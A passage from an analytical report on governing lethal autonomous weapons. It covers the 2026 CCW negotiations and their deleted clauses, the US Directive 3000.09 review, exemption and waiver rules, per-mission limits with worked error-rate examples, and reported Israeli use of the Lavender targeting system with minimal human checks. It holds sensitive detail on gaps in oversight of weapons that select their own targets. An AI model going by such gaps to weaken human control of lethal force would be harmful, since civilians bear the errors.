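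The exception might be broad enough to cover the drone strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, where people and software reportedly shared the choice of target. If the tanks and pumps count as a group that the operators had determined, the drone was not an autonomous weapon in that attack, and none of the special rules would apply to it. The law of war would still protect the civilians there. Negotiators could narrow the exception by requiring personnel to identify each object in the group and by ending the exception when the group disperses. They could also write the chair's reading into the clause. Colombia has already asked that future work build on his declaration as well as on the report.

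### Four prohibitions, one of them deleted

The first prohibition in the December draft covers weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with the law of war. The second forbids using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. The third forbids attacks on civilians. Under the fourth, states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, except the few they need for training and countermeasures.

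The chair deleted the fourth on 3 September. According to the UN's transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it implies a treaty. "Should" was also risky because it might weaken duties that states already have. Anyone who drafts a non-binding text about binding law faces this problem.

Delegates discussed the adopted report at a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Brazil complained that the group had diluted the prohibitions and failed to recognise the one on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. The ICRC also noted that the report lacked a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, although the ban had enjoyed broad support throughout. France, however, said the report contained "clear prohibitions".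 These accounts are compatible if the remaining prohibitions only repeat existing law, which would fit the ICRC's description of the report as recalling general principles and rules.

The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, but the missing clause would have had practical value because it focused on individual attacks. A general ban on indiscriminate weapons can lead to arguments about the weapon as a whole. Under the clause, a commander would have had to show that a drone's effects were foreseeable and limited at the specific place and time of the attack.

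### Control and human judgement

The December draft declares that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of autonomous weapons within the law. It then lists measures that states should take:

- Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and people give due regard to ethical considerations.
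- Ensure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- Ensure that the system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission.
- Ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
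- Confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

Under the second measure, an army that describes an hour of searching and shooting as a single attack would at least have to set the duration and the number of shots beforehand. But the draft contains no figures, so the army could still choose generous limits.

This list changed several times in 2026. The July draft dropped the restriction to military objects, which ICRC regretted in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), but kept the other limits. In Human Rights Watch's statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), delivered three days before the adoption, Bonnie Docherty listed scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements among the elements to keep.

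It is uncertain whether these limits survived the last days of bargaining. Brazil, Norway, Ireland and France all said afterwards what had been lost, and none mentioned the limits. But Norway also said the elements list only some of the measures relevant to human control, and the ICRC regretted that the report lacks the specific operational guidance that developers and users need. A legislator who wants to rely on the limits should check them against the wording of the final report.

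The evidence on the third measure is clearer. According to Norway, a requirement that humans authorise material changes to mission and target parameters did not reach the final text, and France noted the same omission. Without that requirement, the text would not specifically prevent a weapon sent to destroy tanks from adding lorries to its targets. Ireland said that the role of ethical perspectives had also been removed.

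The central phrase also changed. Docherty had urged the group to attach "human" to both judgement and control, but the group settled on "control and human judgment", in which "human" modifies only "judgment". Taken alone, the phrase would allow software to exercise the control. According to the UN transcript, Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Italy described the control as "exercised directly or indirectly". Indirect control could mean a mission planner's settings or an engineer's design, which again raises the concern of Boulanin and colleagues that early involvement cannot replace control at the point of use.

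In March 2026 the text under discussion still included "context-appropriate", according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. In September, delegates describing the adopted version spoke only of control and human judgement. They may have been shortening the phrase, so this does not prove that the group deleted the adjective. If it did, states no longer have to settle which of the adjective's two readings is right.

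### Testing, understanding and accountability

The December draft asks states to review whether a new weapon is lawful and to repeat the review after modifications that significantly affect its targeting functions or effects. It also asks states to test weapons, including through realistic simulations, to train users, and to reduce data bias and automation bias.

The July draft went further by requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in paragraph 39(c). In ordinary technical use, a weapon is predictable if its users can foresee what it will do, and reliable if it does so consistently. It is traceable if an investigator can reconstruct what happened, and explainable if people can understand why the system classified an object as it did. A weapon can have one of these properties without another. For example, a drone that always attacks the largest heat source is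 predictable, but it is not traceable if it keeps no log.

These differences troubled some delegations. In a UN transcript from the final session, one speaker said it was difficult to use terms with separate technical meanings, and suggested asking whether a system is "sufficiently or adequately predictable and explainable to inform the human judgment". The chair acknowledged on 3 September that some states did not regard the terms as agreed language in the law of war, and he added clarifications to try to keep them in the text. The terms were dropped the following day, which Brazil, Norway, Ireland and Cuba all regretted. Brazil said that every previous version had referred to reliability, predictability and traceability, but the December draft does not use these words.

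The chair also weakened the remaining requirement, which concerns understanding. In December, states had to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects. By September, they had to ensure only that people *could* understand these things, because the chair considered actual understanding difficult to guarantee. The air-defence gun in the earlier hypothetical case would pass this weaker test. Its manufacturer had described the dangerous fault in a technical annex, so the crew could have understood it, but nobody had told them about it. The difficulty of guaranteeing understanding is a poor reason to drop the requirement, since an examiner can find out whether a crew understands a weapon by asking them.

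Ireland and France reported that the text no longer included a duty to review modified weapons. This is a large gap for weapons that depend on software, because an update can change what a weapon recognises without altering anything an inspector can see. At the same meeting, the United States said the group needed more time to work out when and how such reviews should happen. Norway confirmed that the text still recognises the need to mitigate bias.

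On accountability, the December draft repeats the group's 2019 principle that people cannot pass responsibility to machines, and the ICRC confirmed that the final report includes it. The draft also requires states to ensure individual accountability through a human chain of command, suppress violations, and have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents. On 3 September the chair reduced one of the accountability paragraphs to its essentials so that it would not interfere in states' internal matters. This was probably the paragraph on internal mechanisms, but his summary does not say what the paragraph covered. France later listed the practical implementation of accountability among the missing elements. The loss of traceability makes this worse, because the principle that people remain responsible is of little use if investigators cannot establish what the weapon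 did or what settings someone had given it.

### The ICRC's ban on weapons that target people

Supporters of a treaty mostly favour a "two-tier" model, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. In the ICRC's version, the prohibited weapons include those that are unpredictable and those that target humans directly. It would limit the targets of all other autonomous weapons, as well as the area, duration, situations and scale of their use. France considers that the September report confirms the two-tier approach, while Cuba regretted that the report did not properly reflect it.

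The ICRC submitted wording for the two provisions it considers most important. The first would ban the development and use of autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people in some other way. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the Ottawa Treaty. The second provision would restrict all other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships.

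The ICRC gives three reasons for the ban. First, it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing, because they would have to recognise civilians and also fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering. Second, police forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law permits police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Third, armed groups or criminals could acquire or modify them.

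The limit to military objectives by nature exists because other objects can quickly become lawful targets or stop being them. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but it regains protection once it returns to civilian service. A weapon given that type of bus as its target in the morning might destroy a bus full of commuters in the afternoon. A tank's status does not change in this way, so a stored profile of a tank is much less likely to go out of date.

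In the reported Ukrainian cases, the ban on targeting people would apply to the swarm near Bakhmut if software did select the fighters it killed. The ban might not apply to the drone in Zaporizhzhia, which was probably aiming at propane tanks, but the limit to objectives that are military by nature would, because a petrol station is not military by nature. Either provision would apply to the drone only if it counts as autonomous, which depends on the exception for specific groups.

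The proposed ban also has weaknesses. It covers development and use but not transfer or stockpiling, even though the ICRC cites the spread of such weapons as one reason for the ban. The deleted fourth prohibition would have covered transfers, but only of weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Compliance would be difficult to verify, because the same drone may attack vehicles or people depending on the target profiles in its memory, and an outside inspector cannot tell which profiles an army has loaded. The ban would also forbid a sentry gun that fires by itself at anyone who enters a minefield, a use that defenders would say endangers few civilians. The ICRC would presumably answer that the gun would also fire at a lost child or a soldier who walks in to surrender.

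### Dignity, unpredictability and existing law

One argument for prohibition is that a person should be killed only if another person has decided that the death is justified. This idea underlies the call by Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, for rules that "reject the automation of killing". When a machine kills whoever matches a profile, nobody has considered the victims individually. More accurate sensors would not meet this objection, because it would apply even to a weapon that never killed a civilian.

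War has long involved killing people whom nobody considered individually. An artillery crew that shells a trench does not know who is in it, and the soldiers killed are no better off because an officer chose the coordinates. If dignity requires attention to each victim, the dignity argument would rule out artillery too. Its defenders can reply that the officer at least decided to attack those people in that place, whereas an autonomous weapon may find its victims an hour later and somewhere else. That difference is real but one of degree. The argument is strong enough to support a ban on autonomous weapons that hunt people, but it gives no reason to restrict a gun that shoots down missiles.

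The argument from unpredictability covers more weapons. A commander cannot judge proportionality without knowing roughly what the weapon will hit. But if tests show that a weapon behaves as expected in a given setting, this objection to using it there largely disappears. The argument therefore supports testing and limits on use more than a permanent ban.

Russia and the United States oppose new binding instruments, arguing that existing law is sufficient. At the preparatory meeting recorded by the UN, Russia said it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions. It agreed that human control is important but wanted to leave the "specific forms and methods" to each state. Under that approach, an auditor could check an army only against standards the army had chosen for itself.

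Those who say existing law is sufficient are right that distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to autonomous weapons, and that a deliberate attack on civilians is a crime whatever the weapon. But the negotiations are evidence that states do not agree on what the law requires for autonomous weapons. When the chair tried to write down how predictable a weapon must be, some delegations objected that the law contained no such agreed term. The United States listed how existing rules apply to these weapons among the subjects that need further work. Austria warned that without legal clarity, "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law.

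Two states could endorse the same sentence and still have different duties under it, as Türkiye's position on the day of the adoption shows. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the detailed rules on attacks. According to the UN transcript, it accepted the elements only on the understanding that every "must" reflects obligations a state already has, and that the elements do not count as settled customary law, which would bind states whatever treaties they have joined. It also denied that the words on human judgement and control create a new standard or require constant direct control.

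The other argument against new restrictions is that autonomy may reduce harm. Russia claimed that autonomous weapons already offer large advantages in this respect. This is plausible, because a frightened soldier may shoot first, while a drone has no fear and can hold its fire even at the risk of being destroyed. Even the UN General Assembly, in its resolution 80/57, recognised that new technologies could help protect civilians better "in certain circumstances". In a 2024 submission, the United States pointed to the Aegis and Phalanx ship-defence systems, which forces have used for decades, in its words, "without controversy".

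Russia offered no figures, however, and experience with ship defences is weak evidence about weapons that search a town. A drone with good sensors may well do less harm than an artillery barrage, but the same drone could be made to require a person's approval before it fires. Autonomy itself reduces harm only when requiring approval would make the result worse, for instance when an incoming missile leaves no time for it. The two-tier model would still permit autonomous defence against missiles. The possible benefits are therefore a reason to draw the restrictions carefully, but they do not show that states should have none.

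### The vote in New York and the result in Geneva

Before the final session, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. The version that emerged disappointed many of them. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute", but it still wanted to begin negotiations at once, as did Brazil, Norway and Ireland. They reasoned that negotiators could start from a weak text and restore the missing parts.

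Others wanted more preparation. The United States asked for a mandate of several years, more annual sessions and technical subgroups. India wanted time for structured deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. China supported continuing to develop rules within the convention and a mandate acceptable to all, but did not commit to a binding treaty. Türkiye went further and rejected using the group's work as a step towards such a treaty.

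In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, took up the question. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes an ICRC statement that 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The Assembly had already passed resolutions on autonomous weapons in its three previous sessions. The Assembly decides by majority, so a few opponents cannot block a resolution, but its resolutions do not oblige states to negotiate or to accept the outcome.

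The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 states supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) cites a Guardian report that Russia obstructed stricter limits and drew out the talks. Ukraine, whose forces use drones with autonomous functions, was among the states that supported or were open to a protocol.

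The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. A group of experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which may be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots objected that the mandate contains no clear path to a treaty, and its director warned that the delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk".

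The new mandate is a modest advance on the old one, because the experts now have to produce an instrument rather than a list of possible elements. Its timing is closer to what the United States and India asked for than to what Austria or Brazil demanded. The consensus rule has not changed, so the states that removed the predictability clause in September can remove it again.

States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate outside the convention, as states did for the Ottawa Treaty. Singapore has warned that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons stayed out of it. South Africa and South Korea fear that parallel talks would split the effort. An outside treaty could include the ICRC's ban in full and could influence arms buyers and manufacturers, but it would bind Russia and the United States only if they joined.

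## Approving a weapon and limiting each use of it

While the Geneva talks continue, each state decides under its own procedures which autonomous weapons its forces may use. Officials first decide whether a weapon may enter service. Commanders then decide, for each mission, where it may search, for how long and for what. Officials can judge how the weapon behaves only in conditions where it has been tested. Commanders know more about where and when it will be used, but usually have to trust that it works well.

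### From legal review to orders

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers reviewing the weapon ask whether a treaty bans that kind of weapon (as one bans blinding lasers), whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at military targets. The answer to the last question hardly varies from place to place for a rifle, but for a drone that picks its own targets, it depends on the software and on what else is in the area. A drone that can tell army lorries from sand dunes might still attack delivery vans in a town, so the lawyers need test results from places like those where the army will use it.

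The duty binds only parties to the protocol, and they do not have to publish their reviews or follow a particular method. The United States is not a party, but its own rules require a legal review when the armed forces intend to buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

In the remaining steps, engineers check that the hardware and software meet their specification, and testers try the weapon in realistic conditions. Senior officials decide whether the results are good enough. Instructors teach crews what the weapon can and cannot do. Crews may switch it on only when allowed by the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when troops may use force. Information can get lost between any two of these steps. In the hypothetical case of the air-base gun, the engineers found the fault during testing, but nobody told the crew.

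### What the US directive requires

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, makes these steps a formal procedure. Paul Scharre, who proposed the three components of meaningful human control with Michael Horowitz, led the working group that drafted the first version in 2012 (introduction to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre, 2023). The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a permanent working group to support the reviewers. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the revision made a vague review process workable without imposing major new limits on what the armed forces may develop.

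Every weapon within the directive's scope must allow its commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Tests must provide sufficient confidence that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that it completes its attacks within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't complete an attack within those limits, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status and switch its functions on and off.

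Autonomous weapons outside a short list of exemptions also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
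| Human judgement | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, doctrine and training make it possible |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Faults in service | The design minimises failures and their consequences | Engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly, and someone monitors for changes that could cause failures |
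| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The second review is more demanding because officials must see results as well as plans. It applies to any weapon the armed forces put into operational use, however they acquired it, so a service cannot avoid the review by calling a deployed weapon a prototype. The directive contains no numerical pass marks. Instead, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

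The 2023 version may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Senator Gallego (2026) asked Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how he would reduce the risks of any revision that speeds up fielding, shortens testing or limits human judgement.

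### No requirement for a human in the loop

The directive does not require a human in the loop for every target, though many people believe it does. In the senior review, officials decide whether the armed forces may develop and field weapons that select and engage targets on their own. The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and that "human judgment over the use of force" refers to broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander's judgement before launch can therefore satisfy this policy, as in the earlier case of the jammed drone that searches a district.

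A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may accurately describe current practice, but the Pentagon could change the practice without changing the directive. The same report describes a revision of US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026 without public disclosure, that envisions AI starting actions while humans monitor it. According to the doctrine, future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

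British policy leaves similar room. The United Kingdom is a party to Additional Protocol I, which requires it to review new weapons. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 Ministry of Defence policy, opposes systems that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their lifecycle. Such involvement can mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting its operating parameters beforehand. Under that wording, a commander could launch a drone that chooses its own targets within preset limits. British officials are reportedly reconsidering a stricter requirement that humans always choose targets. In both countries, officials describe a practice that is stricter than the published policy, and an auditor who had only the policy could not hold anyone to that practice.

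### Exemptions, waivers and Congress

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously. (The Congressional Research Service's summary extends the senior review to some semi-autonomous weapons, but the directive itself exempts them.)
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks. They may select only objects as targets, not people.
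- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against objects.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming them.

The air-base gun would fall under the second exemption if its crew could stop it in time, so no under secretary would have to examine it before it entered service. The exemption removes only this senior review, so the gun would still need testing, a legal review and a trained crew. There is a good case for exempting a gun that protects people from missiles, since its crew has no time to consider each shot and its targets are rarely civilian. The case is weaker for the third exemption, which covers weapons that defend machines with nobody on board and, unlike the second, does not require the attack to be sudden or massed.

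Some systems fall outside the directive, including mines, unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system. Horowitz, who headed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office in 2023, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that the department left out cyber systems because other policies already covered them. Software that only proposes targets is probably outside the directive too, because it is not a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. This change would bring some of the most influential military AI under review, but it would need a careful boundary so that routine software changes, such as updates to a digital map,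 did not require approval from three senior officials.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", at the request of any of the officials who conduct it. The waiver covers the approvals and the checks that those officials make. The waiver clause does not mention the directive's general requirements for testing, training and legal review, which are in other sections, so an auditor who finds a waiver should still ask for the test results and the legal review. The directive sets no maximum duration for a waiver.

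Congress has added three duties to inform it. The Congressional Research Service lists them:

- The defence secretary must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons.
- The secretary must report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
- The secretary must notify the committees of any waiver.

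The third duty gives the secretary 30 days after issuing a waiver to notify Congress, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The notification must describe the weapon, the rationale and the expected duration. The same section adds legal reviews to the annual report. Congress can use the notification to question a waiver, but its approval isn't required, and the weapon may have been in combat for a month by the time the notification arrives. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee approved stricter, detailed requirements for autonomous weapons in 2026, while the House version mainly told the Pentagon to update its directive. The association considered the Senate text's prospects uncertain.

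### Setting limits for each mission

No review in Washington or London can establish how many civilian lorries will be on a particular road on a particular afternoon. A commander can deal with that uncertainty by setting limits before launch, much like those in the Geneva draft. Five matter most:

- Target type determines which objects the weapon may attack. Fewer civilian vehicles resemble a tank than resemble an army lorry.
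- Area determines how many civilian objects the weapon can encounter. A small area is also easier to check beforehand.
- Duration limits how much can change after the commander last looked.
- The number of engagements caps the harm that a faulty weapon can do before it has to stop or ask.
- The ability to recall the weapon lets a person cancel the mission when something changes, as long as the radio link works and somebody is paying attention.

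An example with invented numbers shows how much these limits can matter. An army sends a drone with several missiles to attack military vehicles along a road. Nothing limits how many vehicles it may attack. Its sensor detects 4 military and 36 civilian vehicles, and its software recognises 90 per cent of the military vehicles but mistakes 2 per cent of the civilian ones for military. On average, the drone makes 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 correct attacks and 36 × 0.02 = 0.72 wrong ones. About 17 per cent of its 4.32 attacks are therefore wrong, even though the software correctly identifies 98 per cent of civilian vehicles.

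The commander now chooses a shorter stretch of road and a shorter time, so the drone encounters the same 4 military vehicles but only 5 civilian ones. The expected number of wrong engagements falls to 0.1, or about 3 per cent of the total. The software is unchanged, so the drone is safer only because of the commander's choice of time and place.

This result holds only if the smaller area still contains all four military vehicles and the drone classifies each vehicle once. If two of the military vehicles are elsewhere, the drone makes 1.8 correct engagements and 0.1 wrong ones, and the share of engagements that are wrong rises to about 5 per cent. A drone that circles for an hour may also see the same bus several times, and could misidentify it each time.

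The most important assumption is that the error rates from testing still hold during the mission. Suppose rain or dust raises the misidentification rate from 2 to 10 per cent and changes nothing else:

| Civilian vehicles | Misidentified | Correct engagements | Wrong engagements | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 2% | 3.6 | 0.72 | 17% |
| 5 | 2% | 3.6 | 0.1 | 3% |
| 36 | 10% | 3.6 | 3.6 | 50% |
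| 5 | 10% | 3.6 | 0.5 | 12% |

In the larger area, half the engagements are now wrong. The tighter limits reduce the deterioration but do not prevent it. This is the main reason to set them even for a weapon that did well in tests, since the commander may not know that conditions have changed.

An average also doesn't show whether errors cluster. If the drone's errors are independent of each other, the chance of at least one wrong engagement is about 52 per cent with 36 civilian vehicles and about 10 per cent with 5. But errors often have a common cause. The drone might make no mistakes on 98 missions out of 100, then on the other two mistake every civilian vehicle for a military one because the sun is low. With 36 civilian vehicles per mission, the long-run average would still be 0.72 wrong engagements per mission, but on the two bad missions the drone would attack all 36 if it had enough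 missiles. Testers who worked only around midday would never see the fault.

A cap on engagements is most useful when errors are clustered in a few missions. If errors are independent, a cap reduces the number of wrong strikes but does little to lower the chance that any given strike is wrong. If they are clustered, a cap of four would allow at most four wrong strikes in each of the two bad missions, and the average number of wrong strikes per mission would fall from 0.72 to no more than 0.08. Directive 3000.09 expressly mentions time and area but not the number of engagements, so a drafter who borrows from it should add a cap.

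None of these percentages determines whether an attack is lawful, because the law of war sets no acceptable error rate and one wrong engagement could destroy an empty van or a full bus. If a person could feasibly check each vehicle before the drone fires, the duty to take precautions may require the commander to order that check, even when the expected error is 3 per cent.

### Updates and untested conditions

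An approval applies to one version of a weapon in a certain range of conditions, and either can change after officials sign it. Under the directive, a modified weapon needs a new senior review when its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. The directive does not define "substantially". The service that owns the weapon first judges whether a change meets that standard, since the working group advises only when asked. A dozen small updates could add up to a different weapon even if none is large enough to trigger a review.

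An update can also make a weapon more dangerous while appearing to improve it. Suppose new software in the example raises the share of military vehicles the drone recognises from 90 to 95 per cent, but doubles the share of civilian vehicles it misidentifies to 4 per cent. With four military and 36 civilian vehicles, the drone would make an average of 3.8 correct engagements and 1.44 wrong ones, and the share of engagements that were wrong would rise from 17 to 27 per cent. Reporting only the recognition rate would hide this increase.

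Retesting partly closes the gap. The directive requires appropriate testing of later changes to ensure that they have not degraded critical safety features, whether or not the weapon goes back to the senior officials. It also requires proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour, but that ability also lets an army change a weapon faster than testers can examine it. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a general software rule has required a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions since 8 September 2026. That review may catch coding mistakes, but reading an image classifier's code reveals little about which lorries it will classify as military.

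The Pentagon is also trying to speed up approvals. A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days after reviewers receive the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. It bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk, and it requires any official who rejects a request to sign an explanation. The department's announcement, published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, adds that the ban on repeat reviews applies only if the configuration is also the same, and that the rules on operational use do not change. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone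 guidance*, reports that Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" of counter-drone guidance in November, so some details may have changed.

Reusing sound test data avoids repeating work, and counter-drone weapons are aimed mainly at machines. The risk is that officials have an incentive to approve, because they must explain a refusal and the published accounts describe no comparable duty for an approval. The rule on safety reviews also works only if someone recognizes that a change is material before deciding that no review is needed.

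Use outside the tested conditions can happen without any update. Commanders must use a weapon as its testing and approval allow, but Just Security notes that certain weapons can operate fully autonomously and are fielded as semi-autonomous by doctrine and policy alone. Such a weapon can avoid the senior review because the first exemption depends on how the armed forces *intend* it to function. If the enemy then jams the radio link, a unit under fire could switch on an autonomous mode that nobody at senior level has examined. The directive forbids this without specific approval, but the unit can still do it. Under the Geneva chair's reading, which depends on what a weapon can do, the same weapon would count as autonomous from the start. A drafter who keeps the American exemption could limit it to weapons whose autonomous mode the unit cannot unlock.

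Under the directive, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment must ensure that acquisition guidance requires a written record of any finding that a weapon is exempt. The record should exist before development and again before fielding. An auditor can at least ask for it at each stage, and a missing record is a warning sign.

Monitoring after deployment should show when a weapon is operating in conditions it wasn't tested for, but that monitoring may not happen. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor them after deployment. Officials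 on four said their requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons. The tenets also come from a memo that officials do not treat as binding. But monitoring is a condition of fielding for a weapon that goes through the senior review, and an official who doesn't know whether anyone will do it is not well prepared to meet that condition.

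### Reviews that outsiders cannot see

In 2019, seven years after the Pentagon created the senior review, the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through it. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes that finding and reports that campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had been reviewed since. A Pentagon official told them he could not comment on individual systems. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

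The silence has several possible explanations. The armed forces may have fielded only exempt weapons, so there was nothing to review. They may have conducted reviews in secret. Or a service may have wrongly classed a weapon as exempt. The first would be reassuring and the last would be a serious failure, but outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct. The annual report to Congress should help the committees that receive it to tell, though the law does not require them to share its contents.

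Some secrecy is justified. If a test report showed that a drone fails when the sun is low, an enemy who read it could move vehicles at those times. That is a reason to keep the results of a review secret, but hardly a reason to hide that the review took place. The Pentagon could publish how many weapons its officials approved, refused, exempted or released under a waiver each year without revealing how to defeat any of them.

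## Checking that the people who approve targets are deciding

The definition in the Geneva draft does not cover software that lists targets for an officer to approve, because the officer intervenes before anything fires. The US directive probably does not cover it either. An army can therefore let a program choose almost every target without falling under the special rules, as long as a person approves each one, even if only by pressing a key.

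An officer might have to review 60 proposed targets in an hour, seeing only a name, a score and a location for each. She can't open the phone intercepts behind the score, the list has usually been right, and her superior will ask about any name she rejects. She has the authority to refuse all 60, but nothing on her screen gives her a reason to refuse any of them, so her review doesn't change who is on the final list.

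The duty to take precautions still applies to her, and it includes doing everything feasible to verify each target, as Human Rights Watch points out in its account of the school strike in Minab. But the duty does not specify how long a check must take or which records the officer must open. Finding out whether she decided anything requires looking at how she and her colleagues work. The most detailed public accounts of this so far come from the wars in Gaza and Iran, though the accounts from both wars rely heavily on anonymous sources.

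### What officers said about Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described an Israeli system called Lavender in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and the Hebrew outlet Local Call. His account, which Progressive Hub republished, relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war and worked with AI that generated targets.

They said Lavender used surveillance data to give almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, depending on how many characteristics of a militant each person matched. People with high scores became potential targets, according to the summary in Fortune (2024). Someone has to choose the score above which a person counts as a fighter, and a lower cut-off lengthens the list by adding weaker matches. Four of the six officers said the list reached as many as 37,000 men at one stage early in the war, according to a Guardian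 report that Ednews reposted.

About two weeks into the war, the army reportedly let officers adopt Lavender's lists automatically, without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the system had marked someone. Intelligence staff had first checked a random sample of several hundred targets by hand, and the claim that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time is based on that check, according to a passage of the article on iSideWith. One source spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man, according to an extract in Longreads (2024). In the Guardian's version, an officer says he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

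Checking a target's sex can expose a mistake only when the person wrongly targeted is a woman. A man who shares a militant's name, or who now uses a militant's old phone, passes the check.

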